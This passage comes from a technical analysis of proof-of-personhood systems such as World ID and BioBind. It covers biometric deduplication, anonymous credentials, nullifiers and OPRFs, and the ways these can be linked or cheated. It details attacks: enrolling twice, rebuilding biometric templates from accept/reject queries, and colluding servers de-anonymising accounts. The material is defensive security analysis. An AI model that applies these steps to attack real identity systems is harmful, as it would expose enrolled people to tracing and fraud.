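Without the one-capture condition, a cheat who controls the submitted data can search with a real template and then insert an encrypted row of zeros. The search correctly finds no match, but the database gains no record of the cheat, who can enrol again. BioBind prevents this with a certified enrolment station that derives all three items from one scan and signs them together. In the design in World's whitepaper, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the servers store the same fragments they used in the search, which also keeps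 the searched and stored templates consistent.

In a *snapshot race*, one person enrols twice by opening two sessions at once, without submitting any false data. Suppose ten people have enrolled and Ana opens two sessions. Both search the same ten records and correctly find no match for her. Her first session adds record 11 and gives her a credential. If the issuer still acts on the second session's result, it adds record 12 and gives her another. Wang and colleagues tested this case on a simplified, unencrypted model of BioZKFHE's database, and the same person was able to enrol twice.

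The proposed fix is to compare record counts. Ana's second session began when the database had 10 records, but it now has 11, so the issuer cancels the session. When she tries again, the new search finds record 11. The rule also cancels the session of an honest person who happens to be enrolling at the same time, and that person has to retry.

At World ID's intended rate of ten newcomers a second, such a strict rule would constantly cancel sessions. Bloemen and colleagues instead process people in batches. In their benchmark, the servers compared 32 newcomers with the database and with each other. This prevents the race within a batch, and also between batches if the servers add each batch's records to the database before checking the next batch.

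In a *dropped merge*, the database operator leaves out a newcomer's record but reports that it was added. BioZKFHE packs thousands of templates into one large encrypted block, and the operator adds a newcomer by adding their ciphertext to the block. A public blockchain stores only a hash of the block. Nobody can compute the new block's hash from the hashes of the old block and the newcomer's ciphertext, so the blockchain can't check the addition. The operator can therefore discard the newcomer's ciphertext and report a new hash. The newcomer gets a credential but no record, so they can enrol again.

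BioBind has committee members repeat the addition and sign the resulting hash. Each member must therefore fetch the newcomer's ciphertext, which is about 200 megabytes in the recommended configuration, or 3.6 petabytes per member for 18 million enrolments. Wang and colleagues stress that a missing check isn't a flaw in BioZKFHE where its model assumes an honest client. Their prototype rejected all the attacks they tried, but it used a simulated committee and isn't yet connected to the real encrypted search. BioBind also has no way to remove a record, which will matter for deletion requests.

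### The bound on double enrolment

Wang and colleagues summarise the remaining risk in one inequality:

P(someone gets two credentials) ≤ ε + *q* × *f*

Here ε covers technical failures, such as a forged signature, two inputs with the same hash, a false proof that passes or a station that derives templates wrongly. The number of enrolment scans by would-be cheats is *q*, and *f* is the highest chance that a new scan fails to match the person's earlier record. Better cryptography can reduce part of ε but not *q* × *f*. BioBind's later checks of the holder don't reduce it either, because a person with two credentials can pass them for both.

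If *f* is 1.8 percent, 50 attempts bring *q* × *f* to 90 percent, which is an upper limit on the chance of at least one success. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be about 60 percent. Since the issuer can't count attempts per person, only staff or the effort of each visit can limit them.

At a 1.8 percent miss rate, the operator who wants 9,999 more credentials would need about 555,000 attempts. The true number would be higher, because each success adds another template of the same face that the system must also fail to match next time. Staff at an enrolment station would notice the repeated attempts long before then, but an app that accepts scans from home might not detect them.

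### How often the face check missed someone

The 1.8 percent comes from a test with the Bosphorus database, in which people pose for a face scanner with set expressions, head turns and coverings. Wang and colleagues enrolled a neutral picture of each of 98 people and treated their other pictures as attempts to enrol again. Of the 3,273 attempts that a staffed station might accept, 1.8 percent escaped detection. Among these attempts, covering the eyes or hair evaded detection most often, at about 6 percent each. But in five of the six misses with covered eyes, the software found no face, and a clerk would probably have asked for another picture. Turning the head by 90 degrees evaded detection in 46 percent of cases, although a clerk should refuse such a scan.

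A separate test used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of celebrity photographs from the web. At the same threshold, the software missed 17.1 percent of 592 second photographs of enrolled people, who were not trying to evade it. It missed a larger share of these photographs than of the disguised faces because lighting and pose vary freely in LFW, while the Bosphorus pictures all come from one scanner under similar conditions.

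The threshold matters as much as the disguise. The last two columns show what the LFW test implies for honest newcomers.

| FMR for which the threshold was set | Changed appearance missed (Bosphorus) | Ordinary duplicates missed (LFW) | Newcomers refused, 1,645 enrolled | Newcomers refused, 1 million enrolled (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.1% | 3.9% | 53.7% | about 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.8% | 17.1% | 6.5% | about 100% |
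| 10⁻⁵ | 4.6% | 40.0% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10.8% | 60.8% | 0.1% | 49% |

By the same extrapolation, the setting that gives 1.8 percent would refuse about half of all newcomers once 10,000 people had enrolled, which makes it too strict for a large issuer to use. Wang and colleagues used a public face model from 2018 and one picture per person, and they expect better models and controlled scans to improve the results. The extrapolation also treats comparisons as independent, which overstated false refusals where they could check it. Even so, the table is a strong argument against using this kind of face check to find duplicates among millions of people.

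### What is known for irises

These figures are for faces because BioBind's prototype compares face templates. Wang and colleagues say an iris version would need its own error estimates. They note that World uses irises to detect duplicate enrolments and faces only to re-check a holder.

Irises will probably do better. In the Bosphorus test, lowering the FMR 100-fold raised the share of missed duplicates sixfold. For irises, Daugman reports from NIST's results that lowering the FMR by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 less than doubles the FNMR. An iris issuer can therefore grow without missing a much larger share of those who try to enrol again.

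The published FNMRs vary widely, though. WorldDAO quotes 0.014 percent for a system that Daugman described and 4.5 percent for NEC's, at different FMRs and on different images. World's own test found no misses among 303 people, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1 percent. This limit is based on the number of people because many images of one person are not independent evidence about other people.

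All these figures come from people who weren't trying to evade the check. In World's test, two scans of one eye from different sessions typically differed in about 20 percent of their bits. Under the both-eyes rule, a cheat would have to push that difference past the 38 percent threshold in one eye. Half-closed lids might do it, but the Orb's software rejects images that are blurred or show too little of the iris. A patterned contact lens is a more serious threat. Like a synthetic iris, it presents a new pattern that matches nobody, so the liveness check has to catch it.

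The *f* in BioBind's bound is still unknown for irises. An issuer could estimate it by paying enrolled people to try to enrol again with contact lenses, eye drops and half-closed eyes. Neither NIST's trillion comparisons nor World's 303-person test included such attempts.

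## Anonymous credentials: proving enrolment without being traced

When the deduplication search finds no match for Ana, the issuer gives her a credential. The simplest credential would be a serial number signed by the issuer. Any platform could check the signature, but Ana would show the same number everywhere. Platforms could then use it to match their records, and the issuer could look up whose number it was. Premise 5 holds only if the issuer cannot recognise the credential when Ana uses it.

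### Blind signatures

David Chaum found a way to do this for digital cash in the early 1980s. His *blind signature* lets the issuer sign a number without seeing it.

In RSA, an older signature scheme, the issuer publishes a modulus *N* and an exponent *e*, and keeps another exponent *d* private. Its signature on a number *m* is the remainder of *m*ᵈ after division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and again taking the remainder, which gives *m* back. In a toy version, *N* is 33, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7, and every result below is a remainder after dividing by 33.

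1. Ana picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2.
2. She sends the issuer 5 × 2³, which is 7.
3. The issuer checks that she is entitled to a token and signs the 7, which gives 7⁷ = 28.
4. Ana divides 28 by her blinding number and gets 14.
5. A platform receives the token 5 with the signature 14. It computes 14³ = 5 and accepts.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the platform sees 5 and 14. Pooling these records doesn't help them trace Ana, because other tokens fit the issuer's records equally well. If her token had been 2, for example, the blinding number 26 would also have produced 7. Even with unlimited computing power, they couldn't tell which token she had.

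Each token is meant to be used once, because two platforms that receive the same token can tell they have the same visitor. Ana therefore needs several tokens. The issuer can't see where she uses them, so with 20 tokens she could join 20 platforms or open 20 accounts on one. The issuer could use a different signing key for each platform, but then it would learn which platforms she wants to join.

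### Signatures that stay on the phone

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed the first fully anonymous credential in 2001, according to *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025). The holder gives a zero-knowledge proof of having the issuer's signature, without ever showing the signature itself. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) names their CL signatures and the BBS signatures of Boneh, Boyen and Shacham as the best-known schemes for such proofs.

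Both can sign several values at once, such as a secret, a birth year and an expiry date. Ana can then reveal the expiry date, prove that her birth year is 2007 or earlier, and keep the secret to herself.

*OrionLink* (2026) sets out the steps for a related scheme, Pointcheval-Sanders signatures. At enrolment, Ana's phone sends the issuer a commitment

*C* = *g*^*r* × *Y*₁^*A*₁ × *Y*₂^*A*₂ × …

where the *A*s are her values, *g* and the *Y*s are public, and the random number *r* hides the values. The phone also proves that the hidden values satisfy the issuer's rules. The issuer signs the commitment and the phone removes *r*. The result is a pair (*h*, *h*^*z*), where *z* depends on the issuer's key and on Ana's values. Raising both halves to the same random power gives a different pair that is equally valid for the same values. The phone does this before each use and then proves that it knows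 values that fit the new pair, so no platform sees the same pair twice.

One credential now works for any number of uses, but if nobody can link those uses, Ana can show hers 10,000 times on one platform and pass for 10,000 people. To count people, the platform also needs a nullifier.

### Semaphore

Semaphore, an open-source protocol that began at the Ethereum Foundation, provides one. It also replaces the issuer's signature with a public list of commitments, and the phone proves in zero knowledge that it holds the secret behind one of them. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes the version that World ID used before 2026, in which the list was on the Ethereum blockchain and the entry for a holder with the secret *s* was the hash *H*(*s*).

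The list is stored as a *Merkle tree*, because a proof that went through a billion entries one by one would be far too slow for a phone. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. Proving that an entry belongs to the tree takes only the neighbouring hash at each level, or 30 hashes for a billion entries. Ana's phone uses her secret and these hashes inside the zero-knowledge proof and reveals only the root.

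The platform has to check that the root is recent. If Ana could use the root from a day when the list had 100 entries, she would be hiding among 100 people.

World's Orb sends the iris code and the commitment in one signed message, so the issuer knows which commitment belongs to which enrolment. This does no harm as long as the phone never reveals the commitment to a platform or the secret to anyone. In BioBind, by Wang and colleagues, the enrolment station likewise receives a hash of the secret but never the secret itself.

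World's proofs used a system called Groth16, which needs a one-time setup. Anyone who kept the random numbers from that setup could forge proofs, and so could someone with a large enough quantum computer. Forged proofs would let in members who don't exist, but they wouldn't expose past users, because a Groth16 proof contains no information about the user's secret. The Block (2026) reports that World's new toolkit, ProveKit, needs no such setup and is designed to withstand quantum attacks.

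### One holder on two platforms

Ana's nullifier is *H*(*s*, *c*), where the context *c* names the platform and, if the platform wishes, a particular action.

As a toy example, suppose the hash adds the context number to the secret, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 251. Ana's secret is 97, and another member, Bo, has the secret 140. A forum has the context number 12 and a marketplace has 30.

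| Attempt | Nullifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana joins the forum | 84 | New, so the forum opens an account |
| Ana joins the marketplace | 65 | New, so the marketplace opens an account |
| Bo joins the forum | 12 | New, so the forum opens an account |
| Ana tries to open a second account on the forum | 84 | Already used, so the forum refuses |

With a real hash, the two platforms couldn't tell by comparing 84 and 65 that the same secret produced both. The issuer, which has only *H*(*s*), couldn't tell either.

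If Ana sent 85 instead of 84, or used a fresh secret, the proof would fail. If she sent the forum the proof she had made for the marketplace, it would still be valid, so the forum also has to check which context the proof was made for.

A platform can also cheat. If the marketplace asks Ana's phone for a proof in the forum's context, it receives 84 and can search the forum's records for that number. WorldDAO therefore warns that users must check the context before they approve a request.

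All this works only if nobody else can compute *s*. If Ana's nullifier were made from her passport number, anyone with the number could compute her nullifier for every platform. *zk-X509* (2026), a design based on existing digital certificates, derives the nullifier from a signature that only the user's private key can make, because banks and government portals already hold the public key. Deriving *s* from an iris with a fuzzy extractor would be risky because an issuer with a scan and the helper data could derive it too.

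### Bans, votes and rate limits

By choosing the context, the platform decides which visits it can link.

| Context | Good for | What the platform can link |
|---|---|---|
| The platform alone | One account each, lasting bans, reputation | Everything the person does there |
| The platform and one action, such as "vote on proposal 12" | Votes, one-off payments | Only repeat attempts at that action |
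| The platform, the day and a use number from 1 to *n* | Rate limits | Only repeats of the same use number |

A stable pseudonym, as in the first row, lets the forum ban Ana. If the forum blocks 84, she can't come back under a new username. She loses little privacy on a forum, because her username already links her posts. People lose more privacy where they would otherwise have no account. The cryptography company TACEO built a voting demonstration in which a visitor casts the same votes under an email address, under a hash of the address and under a separate nullifier for each vote. The hash hides the address, but an observer can still reconstruct the visitor's full voting pattern.

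A single-use nullifier for each vote prevents that, but it also means a platform that catches someone selling a vote on proposal 12 can't exclude that person from proposal 13.

To set a quota, the platform accepts *n* different contexts per period. If it allows 20 messages a day, Ana's phone can compute 20 unrelated nullifiers for today and 20 more for tomorrow. An operator with *k* credentials can send at most 20*k* messages a day, and the platform can't tell which messages came from the same credential. Bans are useless here because the sender has already used up a spam message's nullifier by the time the platform finds the message, and the other 19 still work.

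The platform could instead give each person one nullifier a day and count how often it appears. It could then block a spammer until midnight, but it could also link all of each person's messages from that day. WorldDAO advises against this counting and recommends separate contexts. That is good advice for votes, but a platform with a lot of spam would have reason to prefer the daily nullifier.

Anonymous blocklists partly avoid the choice between banning users and keeping their posts unlinkable. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* presents one such scheme, SNARKBlock. In these schemes, each post carries a random number and a hash of that number with the poster's secret. To ban the poster, the platform adds the pair to a blocklist. Before anyone posts again, their phone must prove that their secret produces none of the hashes on the list. The banned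 person can no longer post, and the platform never learns which posts share an author. This takes extra computation because the proof has to cover every entry on the list. The same work's zk-promises framework extends the idea to reputation.

### What happens when a phone goes missing

Suppose Ana loses her phone and has no backup of *s*. She can't use her credential, and deduplication prevents her from enrolling again. If the issuer replaces her entry with one for a new secret, all her nullifiers change. The forum then treats her as a new person and gives her a second account, even if it had banned the first. Someone who reported a lost phone every month could get 12 extra accounts a year on every platform.

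Theft is worse, because a thief with *s* can use the credential and can also compute *H*(*s*, *c*) for every platform's name and compare the results with any leaked records. As TACEO points out, one stolen key exposes every nullifier its owner has ever used. Replacing the key does not protect records made with the old one.

Both problems come from using one secret for two purposes. The secret proves that the person at the phone is the holder, so it must be replaceable, but it also determines the nullifiers, which must never change.

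### Nullifiers from an OPRF

An OPRF, the server-assisted hash that can also protect templates, separates the two jobs by adding a second secret that the servers hold. The phone disguises its input before sending it to the servers and removes the disguise from the result.

TACEO's version uses points on an elliptic curve. To illustrate the principle with small numbers, this example uses remainders after division by 23 and sets the servers' key to 5.

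1. The phone hashes its input to a number, say 3. It picks a random exponent, 4, and sends 3⁴ = 12.
2. The servers return 12⁵ = 18.
3. The phone computes 18³ = 13. The exponents 4 and 3 cancel, because raising any of these numbers to the twelfth power leaves it unchanged. The result is therefore the same as 3⁵, the servers' key applied to the original 3.
4. The phone hashes 13 to get the nullifier.

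The servers can hold this key as secret shares, as World ID's servers hold iris codes. Suppose two servers hold the shares 6 and 7, which are the values of 5 + *x* at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. They return 12⁶ = 9 and 12⁷ = 16. The phone squares the first answer and divides by the second, which gives 12⁵ = 18 because 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. In general, any *t* of the servers can answer together, and fewer than *t* learn nothing about the key.

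The servers also publish a commitment to their key and prove that they used that key. Otherwise a dishonest server could answer with a different key, which would give a cheat a new nullifier and a second account.

The drawback of an OPRF is that the phone can no longer work alone. TACEO estimates that using 13 servers around the world, seven of which must answer, would add about 0.3 seconds to the roughly one second the phone takes to make its proof. If too few servers are running, nobody can open an account. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy for institutions, therefore advises against an OPRF where an ordinary hash is good enough.

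### World ID 4.0

In April 2026, World announced a new version of World ID with an account for each person, keys that holders can replace and recover, and "one-time-use nullifiers". Each World ID is now a numbered entry in a public registry and can have up to seven keys at once, for example one for each device. Holders can also add or remove keys.

In World's protocol code, a phone obtains a nullifier as the output of an OPRF. The platform sends the phone a signed request with its own identifier, the action and an expiry time. The phone hashes the holder's registry number together with the platform's identifier and the action. It signs this hash with one of its keys, blinds the hash, and proves in zero knowledge that the key belongs to the holder's entry in the registry. Without this proof, anyone could ask the servers for the nullifiers of every registry number in turn, because the numbers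 are easy to guess.

The key signs the request but isn't one of the three inputs, so replacing it doesn't change any nullifier. If Ana loses her phone, a *recovery agent*, a party listed in her account in advance, can install a new key at the same registry number. The forum still recognises 84, so she can't get a second account or escape a ban, which is an improvement on the Semaphore version.

The improvement against theft is smaller. A thief with Ana's key can't compute her past nullifiers offline, but can ask the servers for them while the key is still in the registry. The thief needs a signed request from each platform, but a sign-up page might well give one to any visitor. Once Ana removes the key, the servers reject requests made with it. The platform's signature also makes it harder for the marketplace to ask for Ana's forum nullifier, since the marketplace would need a request that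 the forum had signed.

Recovery requires a new kind of trust, because whoever controls the recovery agent can install their own key and take over the World ID. A change of agent takes effect only after a waiting period, during which the holder can cancel it, so a thief can't quietly appoint an accomplice. The agent also has to know which registry number belongs to the person asking for help. The old design relied on a secret that only Ana had. A registry number isn't secret, so her privacy now depends on the servers' key. World's wallet code lists five servers, all under TACEO's domain, which makes collusion among them a serious question.

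The servers also can't simply change their key after a leak. IPTF notes that a new key changes the outputs, so everyone could open a second account everywhere. The servers can divide the same key into new shares, which protects against a thief who collects shares slowly but not against one who already has enough of them. A quantum computer could also work out the key from the public commitment, and IPTF says OPRFs designed to resist this are still at the research stage. ProveKit's protection against forged proofs doesn't prevent this attack on the key.

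World defines a nullifier as a one-time identifier for a user, a platform and an action. Ana gets the same nullifier whenever she repeats the action, and the platform is supposed to accept it only once. For later visits, World uses a separate *session* identifier, which its code computes from the registry number and an OPRF output based on a random seed. The platform stores this identifier, including the seed, and sends it back when Ana returns, so that her phone can prove she is the same person as before. Because the seed is random, Ana can start any number of sessions, and a platform that checked only sessions could not limit how many accounts she opens. It therefore needs to check the nullifier when she opens an account and the session when she logs in.

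The platform itself also has to refuse repeated nullifiers. Until April 2026, World's online verification service returned an error if it received a nullifier for the second time. The developer Takaros999 (2026) changed it in *fix* to report success with a note that the nullifier is a repeat, so that companies could re-check old proofs for their audit logs. A platform that checks only for "success" would give Ana her second account. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a guide for developers who use World ID on another blockchain, likewise tells them to keep their own record of used nullifiers.

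An outside audit, Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026), lists six faults in the programs that define the new system's zero-knowledge proofs. Three are in a variant that the deployed system doesn't use. TACEO fixed all six. The audit didn't cover the software that checks the proofs, although the proof programs leave several necessary checks to it, and the auditors recommended a separate review of that software.

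### Two formal designs from 2026

World's documentation explains what the parts do but doesn't prove that the whole is secure. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) supplies definitions that such a proof needs. It describes *ideal functionalities*, imaginary trusted parties that do exactly what the system should do and reveal nothing else. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the imaginary party. The definitions cover resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability between contexts, and the paper gives efficient constructions that meet them.

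The framework has two kinds of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which certify that the holder is unique and can include basic attributes such as age. People issue *verifiable relationship credentials* to each other, as evidence of reputation and real-world dealings. With zero-knowledge proofs, Ana could show a platform that she is a unique person and that several other unique people vouch for her, without naming any of them.

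The relationship credentials could make a bought or rented identity less useful, because a stranger's credential comes with no history. But an operator who controls 50 real credentials can have them vouch for each other. This adds no identities, since each needs its own personhood credential, though the resulting reputations are worth very little. The framework also relies on the authorities to determine who is unique. It shows how to convey that fact to a platform safely, but if a false iris got past the issuer, the platform would accept the resulting credential too.

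*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) presents a blockchain registry that allows one wallet per person. The user starts with a credential in which an issuer has signed a fixed identifier, such as a national identity number. A first zero-knowledge proof authorises the OPRF servers to process the blinded identifier. A second proves that the servers' response is correct and ties the resulting nullifier to a wallet. A program on the blockchain then rejects any nullifier it has already recorded.

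In a test with one credential and three servers on the same premises, the prototype registered the wallet and refused a second registration. The proof took about 65 seconds to compute on one thread of a desktop processor, which would be a long wait on a phone. Ana also gets one nullifier for the whole registry instead of one per platform, so anything she does with that wallet is visible as the work of one person.

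Vozda and colleagues state that their guarantee requires each person to have exactly one identifier, which never changes and which no one else shares. An iris scan can't serve as this identifier because it varies from one visit to the next. Issuers must also coordinate so that a second issuer doesn't assign Ana a second identifier, and the OPRF key must stay the same.

Their privacy guarantee holds against the public and against any group of servers smaller than the threshold, but not against an issuer that probes its own identifiers. Because the issuer knows Ana's number and can sign credentials, it can issue itself one containing her number, run the protocol and obtain her nullifier. It can then use the nullifier to find her wallet in the public registry.

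## What can still be linked

The fifth premise is that nobody can trace a person to an account or an account to a person. For each enrolment, the issuer keeps an enrolment record, which consists of a template in some protected form and the public entry for the holder's credential. Tracing in either direction requires linking the body to this record and the record to the account.

### From body to record

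No design can remove this link completely. If Ana tries to enrol again, the issuer has to refuse her, so some computation must compare her new scan with the stored data and return "already enrolled". Anyone who can run that computation on a scan of Ana learns that she has a credential, however well the issuer protects its data. This is also relevant to whether a protected template is still personal data in law. A state that has detained Ana can learn that she has a credential without a stored scan, by taking her to an enrolment station and seeing whether the issuer turns her away.

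An issuer can still limit who may run a search and how much the result reveals. The World ID search that Bloemen and colleagues designed returns a single bit, which shows that Ana has enrolled but not which public entry is hers.

An issuer's records may still link a person's iris code to their commitment. In the older World ID design that WorldDAO describes, the uniqueness service received each iris code together with its commitment, stored the code and passed the commitment on. An issuer that kept the incoming messages, or only their timestamps, could match the two. It can delete the pairing, but the person can't check that it did.

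### From record to account

Cryptography protects much better against linking. If a random secret on Ana's phone determines both her public entry and her nullifiers, the issuer and a platform cannot calculate which entry belongs to which account, even if they pool all their records.

The table applies this to the five parties who might attempt a trace. It assumes that only the phone holds the secret, as in Semaphore.

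| Who | Body to record | Record to account |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Can check anyone it scans, and can find their public entry if it kept the pairing | Learns nothing from the proofs |
| Platform | Learns nothing unless the user also sends a photo or document | Knows only that the holder is on the list |
| Issuer and platform together | Same as the issuer | Learn nothing from the proofs, but can compare times, network addresses and payments |
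| Data thief | Can check anyone if the templates are unprotected, but nobody with one server's shares or with ciphertexts and no key | Can make the same comparisons with both sets of logs |
| State with a scan of the person | Can check the person if it can get the search run | Can demand everyone's logs and seize the phone |

### Rebuilding a template from yes-or-no answers

An attacker who can't read a protected template may still be able to reconstruct it by querying the system that uses it. In October 2026, Rahimi and colleagues showed how to do this against one-to-one verification. The attacker claims to be a particular user, submits a list of numbers in place of a face template, and learns only whether the system accepts it.

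If the system accepts any template within distance *T* of the stored one, the accepted templates fill a sphere centred on the stored template. An attacker can find the stored template from points on the sphere's surface.

1. The attacker submits other people's templates until the system accepts one. This takes 1/FMR attempts on average.
2. Starting from the accepted template, the attacker moves a distance of 2*T* in a random direction, which leads out of the sphere.
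3. The attacker tries the point halfway between the inside and outside points, keeps the half of the line that crosses the surface, and repeats this *P* times.
4. The attacker does the same in *d* + 1 directions, where *d* is the number of values in a template.
5. The attacker calculates which point lies at distance *T* from all the surface points.

With only two values per template, three surface points are enough to find the stored template. Suppose *T* is 5 and the attacker has found (7, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 6). If the stored template is (*x*, *y*), the first point gives the equation (7 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² = 25, and the others give similar ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and the third from the second, removes the squared terms and leaves −4*x* + 8*y* = 0 and 10 − 6*x* + 2*y* = 0. The stored template is therefore (2, 1).

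The whole attack takes about 1/FMR + *P*(*d* + 1) attempts, where FMR is the false match rate, *d* is the number of dimensions in the template, and *P* is the number of halvings used to locate each surface point. Twenty halvings locate a point to within about a millionth of the starting distance. For a face template with *d* = 512 and *P* = 20, locating the points takes 20 × 513, or 10,260, attempts. At an FMR of 0.1 percent, the first step adds 1,000 attempts, for a total of 11,260.

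Rahimi and colleagues tried this on two face recognisers and two sets of photographs, targeting 300 people from each set. In 97.6 to 100 percent of cases, the error in the rebuilt template was less than 1 percent of the matching threshold. They then added an image generator trained on faces, which steers the solution towards templates that real faces produce. With the generator, they needed only about 2,000 attempts.

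The attack takes only about 50 well-chosen attempts if a system returns similarity scores instead of yes or no. Hiding the scores is therefore worthwhile, even though it doesn't stop the attack. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that World's newer multi-party system avoids handling the distances between iris codes in plain form.

For premise 5, the attack matters most when the attacker starts from an account. If a service restores lost accounts after a face check, an attacker who knows only an account's name could claim to be its owner, recover the template, rebuild a face from it and run that face through a search engine. The FMRs in the experiments were loose, at 1 and 0.1 percent. At an FMR of one in a million, the first step would take a million attempts. An attacker with a photograph of the owner could skip that step, but would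 already know who the owner is.

### What sealed devices and attempt limits prevent

The attack works only if the attacker can submit any numbers they like, as often as they like. Scanning a real face can't supply those numbers, because each attempt needs exact values that no face would produce on request. A sealed device that signs only templates from live scans therefore blocks the attack as long as its signing key stays secret.

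Wang and colleagues assign this job to BioBind's authentication device, which also limits the number of attempts. At ten attempts a day, 10,260 attempts would take nearly three years and 2,000 would take 200 days. Locking the account after ten failures would be stricter, but it would let anyone lock Ana out by failing on purpose. Rahimi and colleagues suggest watching for attempts that get steadily closer to the threshold, or adding randomness to the decisions. Randomness would probably only slow the attack, since an attacker can repeat each attempt and use the majority result.

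They tested only one-to-one face checks, so applying the attack to deduplication is an inference. A deduplication search accepts anything close to any of *N* records, so the first step would take about 1/(*N* × FMR) attempts. With 18 million people enrolled and an FMR of 10⁻¹⁰, that is about 560 attempts instead of 10 billion. The attacker would recover some member's template but could not choose whose.

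Deduplication does have an unintended defence. When the search finds no match, the issuer enrols the newcomer, so each failed attempt becomes a record. The attacker's next attempt is close enough to match that record, which leads the attacker back to their own data. This defence fails if the attacker can learn the result and abandon the enrolment before the issuer adds the record. An issuer should therefore also count abandoned searches per device, because it doesn't yet know who the newcomer is.

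Rahimi and colleagues leave irises to future work. A similar method would probably work on iris codes for someone with unrestricted access to the matching system. They could start with a code that only just matches, flip one bit at a time and check whether the result changes. World ID's codes have 12,800 bits, so this would take up to 12,800 attempts per eye.

### Network addresses

A phone needs the neighbouring hashes from the Merkle tree to prove that its entry is on the list. Computing them on the phone would require downloading the whole list, which would be several gigabytes at a billion members. In the older World ID design, the phone instead requested the hashes from an indexing service by sending it the phone's own entry. The service could then link the phone's network address to that entry, which WorldDAO calls "a minor breach of privacy".

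The breach is more serious if the indexer and a platform compare logs. Suppose the indexer receives a request for entry 7,041 at 10:05:01, and someone at the same network address opens a forum account two seconds later. The two operators have probably linked the record to the account without breaking any cryptography. If the issuer knows whose eye belongs to entry 7,041, it can then connect the account to that person. WorldDAO describes the indexer as part of the same infrastructure as the sign-up service.

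Routing the request through an anonymity network would hide the address. Another option is private information retrieval, which lets a phone look up an entry without showing the server which one. WorldDAO's *Footnotes* estimates that this would take 10 seconds of multi-core computing per request. For World ID 4.0, Worldcoin's *world-id-protocol* lists an indexer that the World Foundation runs, but users may run their own or read the blockchain directly. Most people will presumably use whichever of these options their app uses.

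Sign-ups can also be monitored at the OPRF servers in World ID 4.0. In the code of World ID's *world-id-proof 0.8.1*, the request to each server includes the platform's identifier, the action and the time. Blinding hides Ana's registry number, but the server's operator can still see that someone at her network address is signing up to that platform. IPTF leaves this problem to a separate anonymity network. With Semaphore, the phone computed its nullifier without contacting a server. A state that wants to know who is joining a dissident forum could therefore learn more from the new design's servers than from any part of the old design except the indexer.

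### Timing, small groups and payments

The older design added commitments in batches to the blockchain, where anyone could read them. At the rate WorldDAO reports, about five enrolments a minute, a batch of 100 covers 20 minutes. Someone who saw Ana at an Orb could narrow her entry down to about 100 commitments without scanning her eye.

Timing can also help link a record to an account. Suppose half of a forum's newcomers enrol only because the forum requires it, and join within ten minutes. If five people enrol each minute, 50 enrol in the ten minutes before a given newcomer joins, and each has about a 1 percent chance of being that newcomer. But if the newcomer's network address points to a town whose only scanner enrolled one person that morning, the forum and the issuer have a strong candidate. Waiting a few days before using a new credential would make the link harder to find, although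 people who enrol in order to join something won't want to wait.

A list of 18 million members offers little protection if the platform serves a small group. In a vote among a company's 12 employees, the proof hides each voter among only 12 people. If all 12 vote the same way, the result shows how everyone voted.

Payments can reveal the links that nullifiers are meant to hide. WorldDAO gives the example of a token that everyone may claim once a month. The month is part of the context, so Ana's nullifier changes each time, but she must also specify a wallet to receive the token. If she always gives the same wallet, anyone can see that one person made all the claims. An exchange that has checked her passport can then supply her name. BioBind has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues note that observers can still see who funded a transaction, even in the version designed to prevent linking.

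### Servers that collude

Two of World ID's three MPC operators could pool their shares to recover the iris codes, then check a scan of Ana against those codes with no limit on attempts. They would still learn nothing about her accounts. The operators that Biometric Update names include universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States, so it is harder for one government to compel two of them.

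Collusion among the OPRF servers is more dangerous because it could expose the link from record to account. According to IPTF, a group that reaches the threshold can compute nullifiers offline for any identifier it knows. World ID's code computes each nullifier from the registry number, the platform and the action. The group could therefore compute the nullifier for every registry number on a given platform and compare the results with the platform's records. Biometric Update reported that World had enrolled 18 million people by April 2026. At an assumed 10,000 computations a second, one processor core could check all of them in 30 minutes. This attack needs no new technique, but it is an inference from the published code and not a known attack.

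The group would then know which registry number belongs to each account, but to identify a person it would also need to know who holds that number. The same code uses the OPRF servers to produce a "blinding factor" for the subject of each credential, apparently to hide the registry number from the issuer. Colluding servers could recompute that factor too. If that is the factor's purpose, an issuer and enough OPRF servers could together trace a person to their accounts.

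IPTF recommends independent operators, financial penalties and a public log of requests. The log wouldn't expose this kind of collusion, because servers that have pooled their keys no longer need to send requests. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes a design where every server has its own key and the nullifier combines all their responses. This would protect everyone as long as at least one server was honest, but nobody could open an account if any server was broken.

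### A seized phone

According to WorldDAO, World offers personal custody, which keeps the images and iris code on the user's phone. This protects them from a thief who breaks into the issuer, but not from someone who takes and unlocks the phone. The phone also holds the credential's key and is probably logged in to Ana's accounts, in which case the police can read those accounts directly.

If Ana has logged out and deleted the apps, the police may still be able to use her key to look for her nullifiers in platforms' records, as a thief could. Under Semaphore they would compute the nullifiers themselves, and under World ID 4.0 they could request them from the OPRF servers until she used another device to remove the key.

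A state can also make Ana operate the phone herself. BeInCrypto reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has argued that giving each person a single digital identity risks enabling coercion, especially under authoritarian regimes. Nullifiers could make such coercion more effective. Without them, Ana could show a harmless decoy to officials who demanded to see her forum account, but on a forum that allows one account per credential, her phone's nullifier identifies the real one.

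### Records that someone decrypts later

A thief can copy encrypted data now and wait for a way to break the encryption. Someone who enrols at 20 will have much the same irises at 80, while a password from 2026 will probably be useless by 2086.

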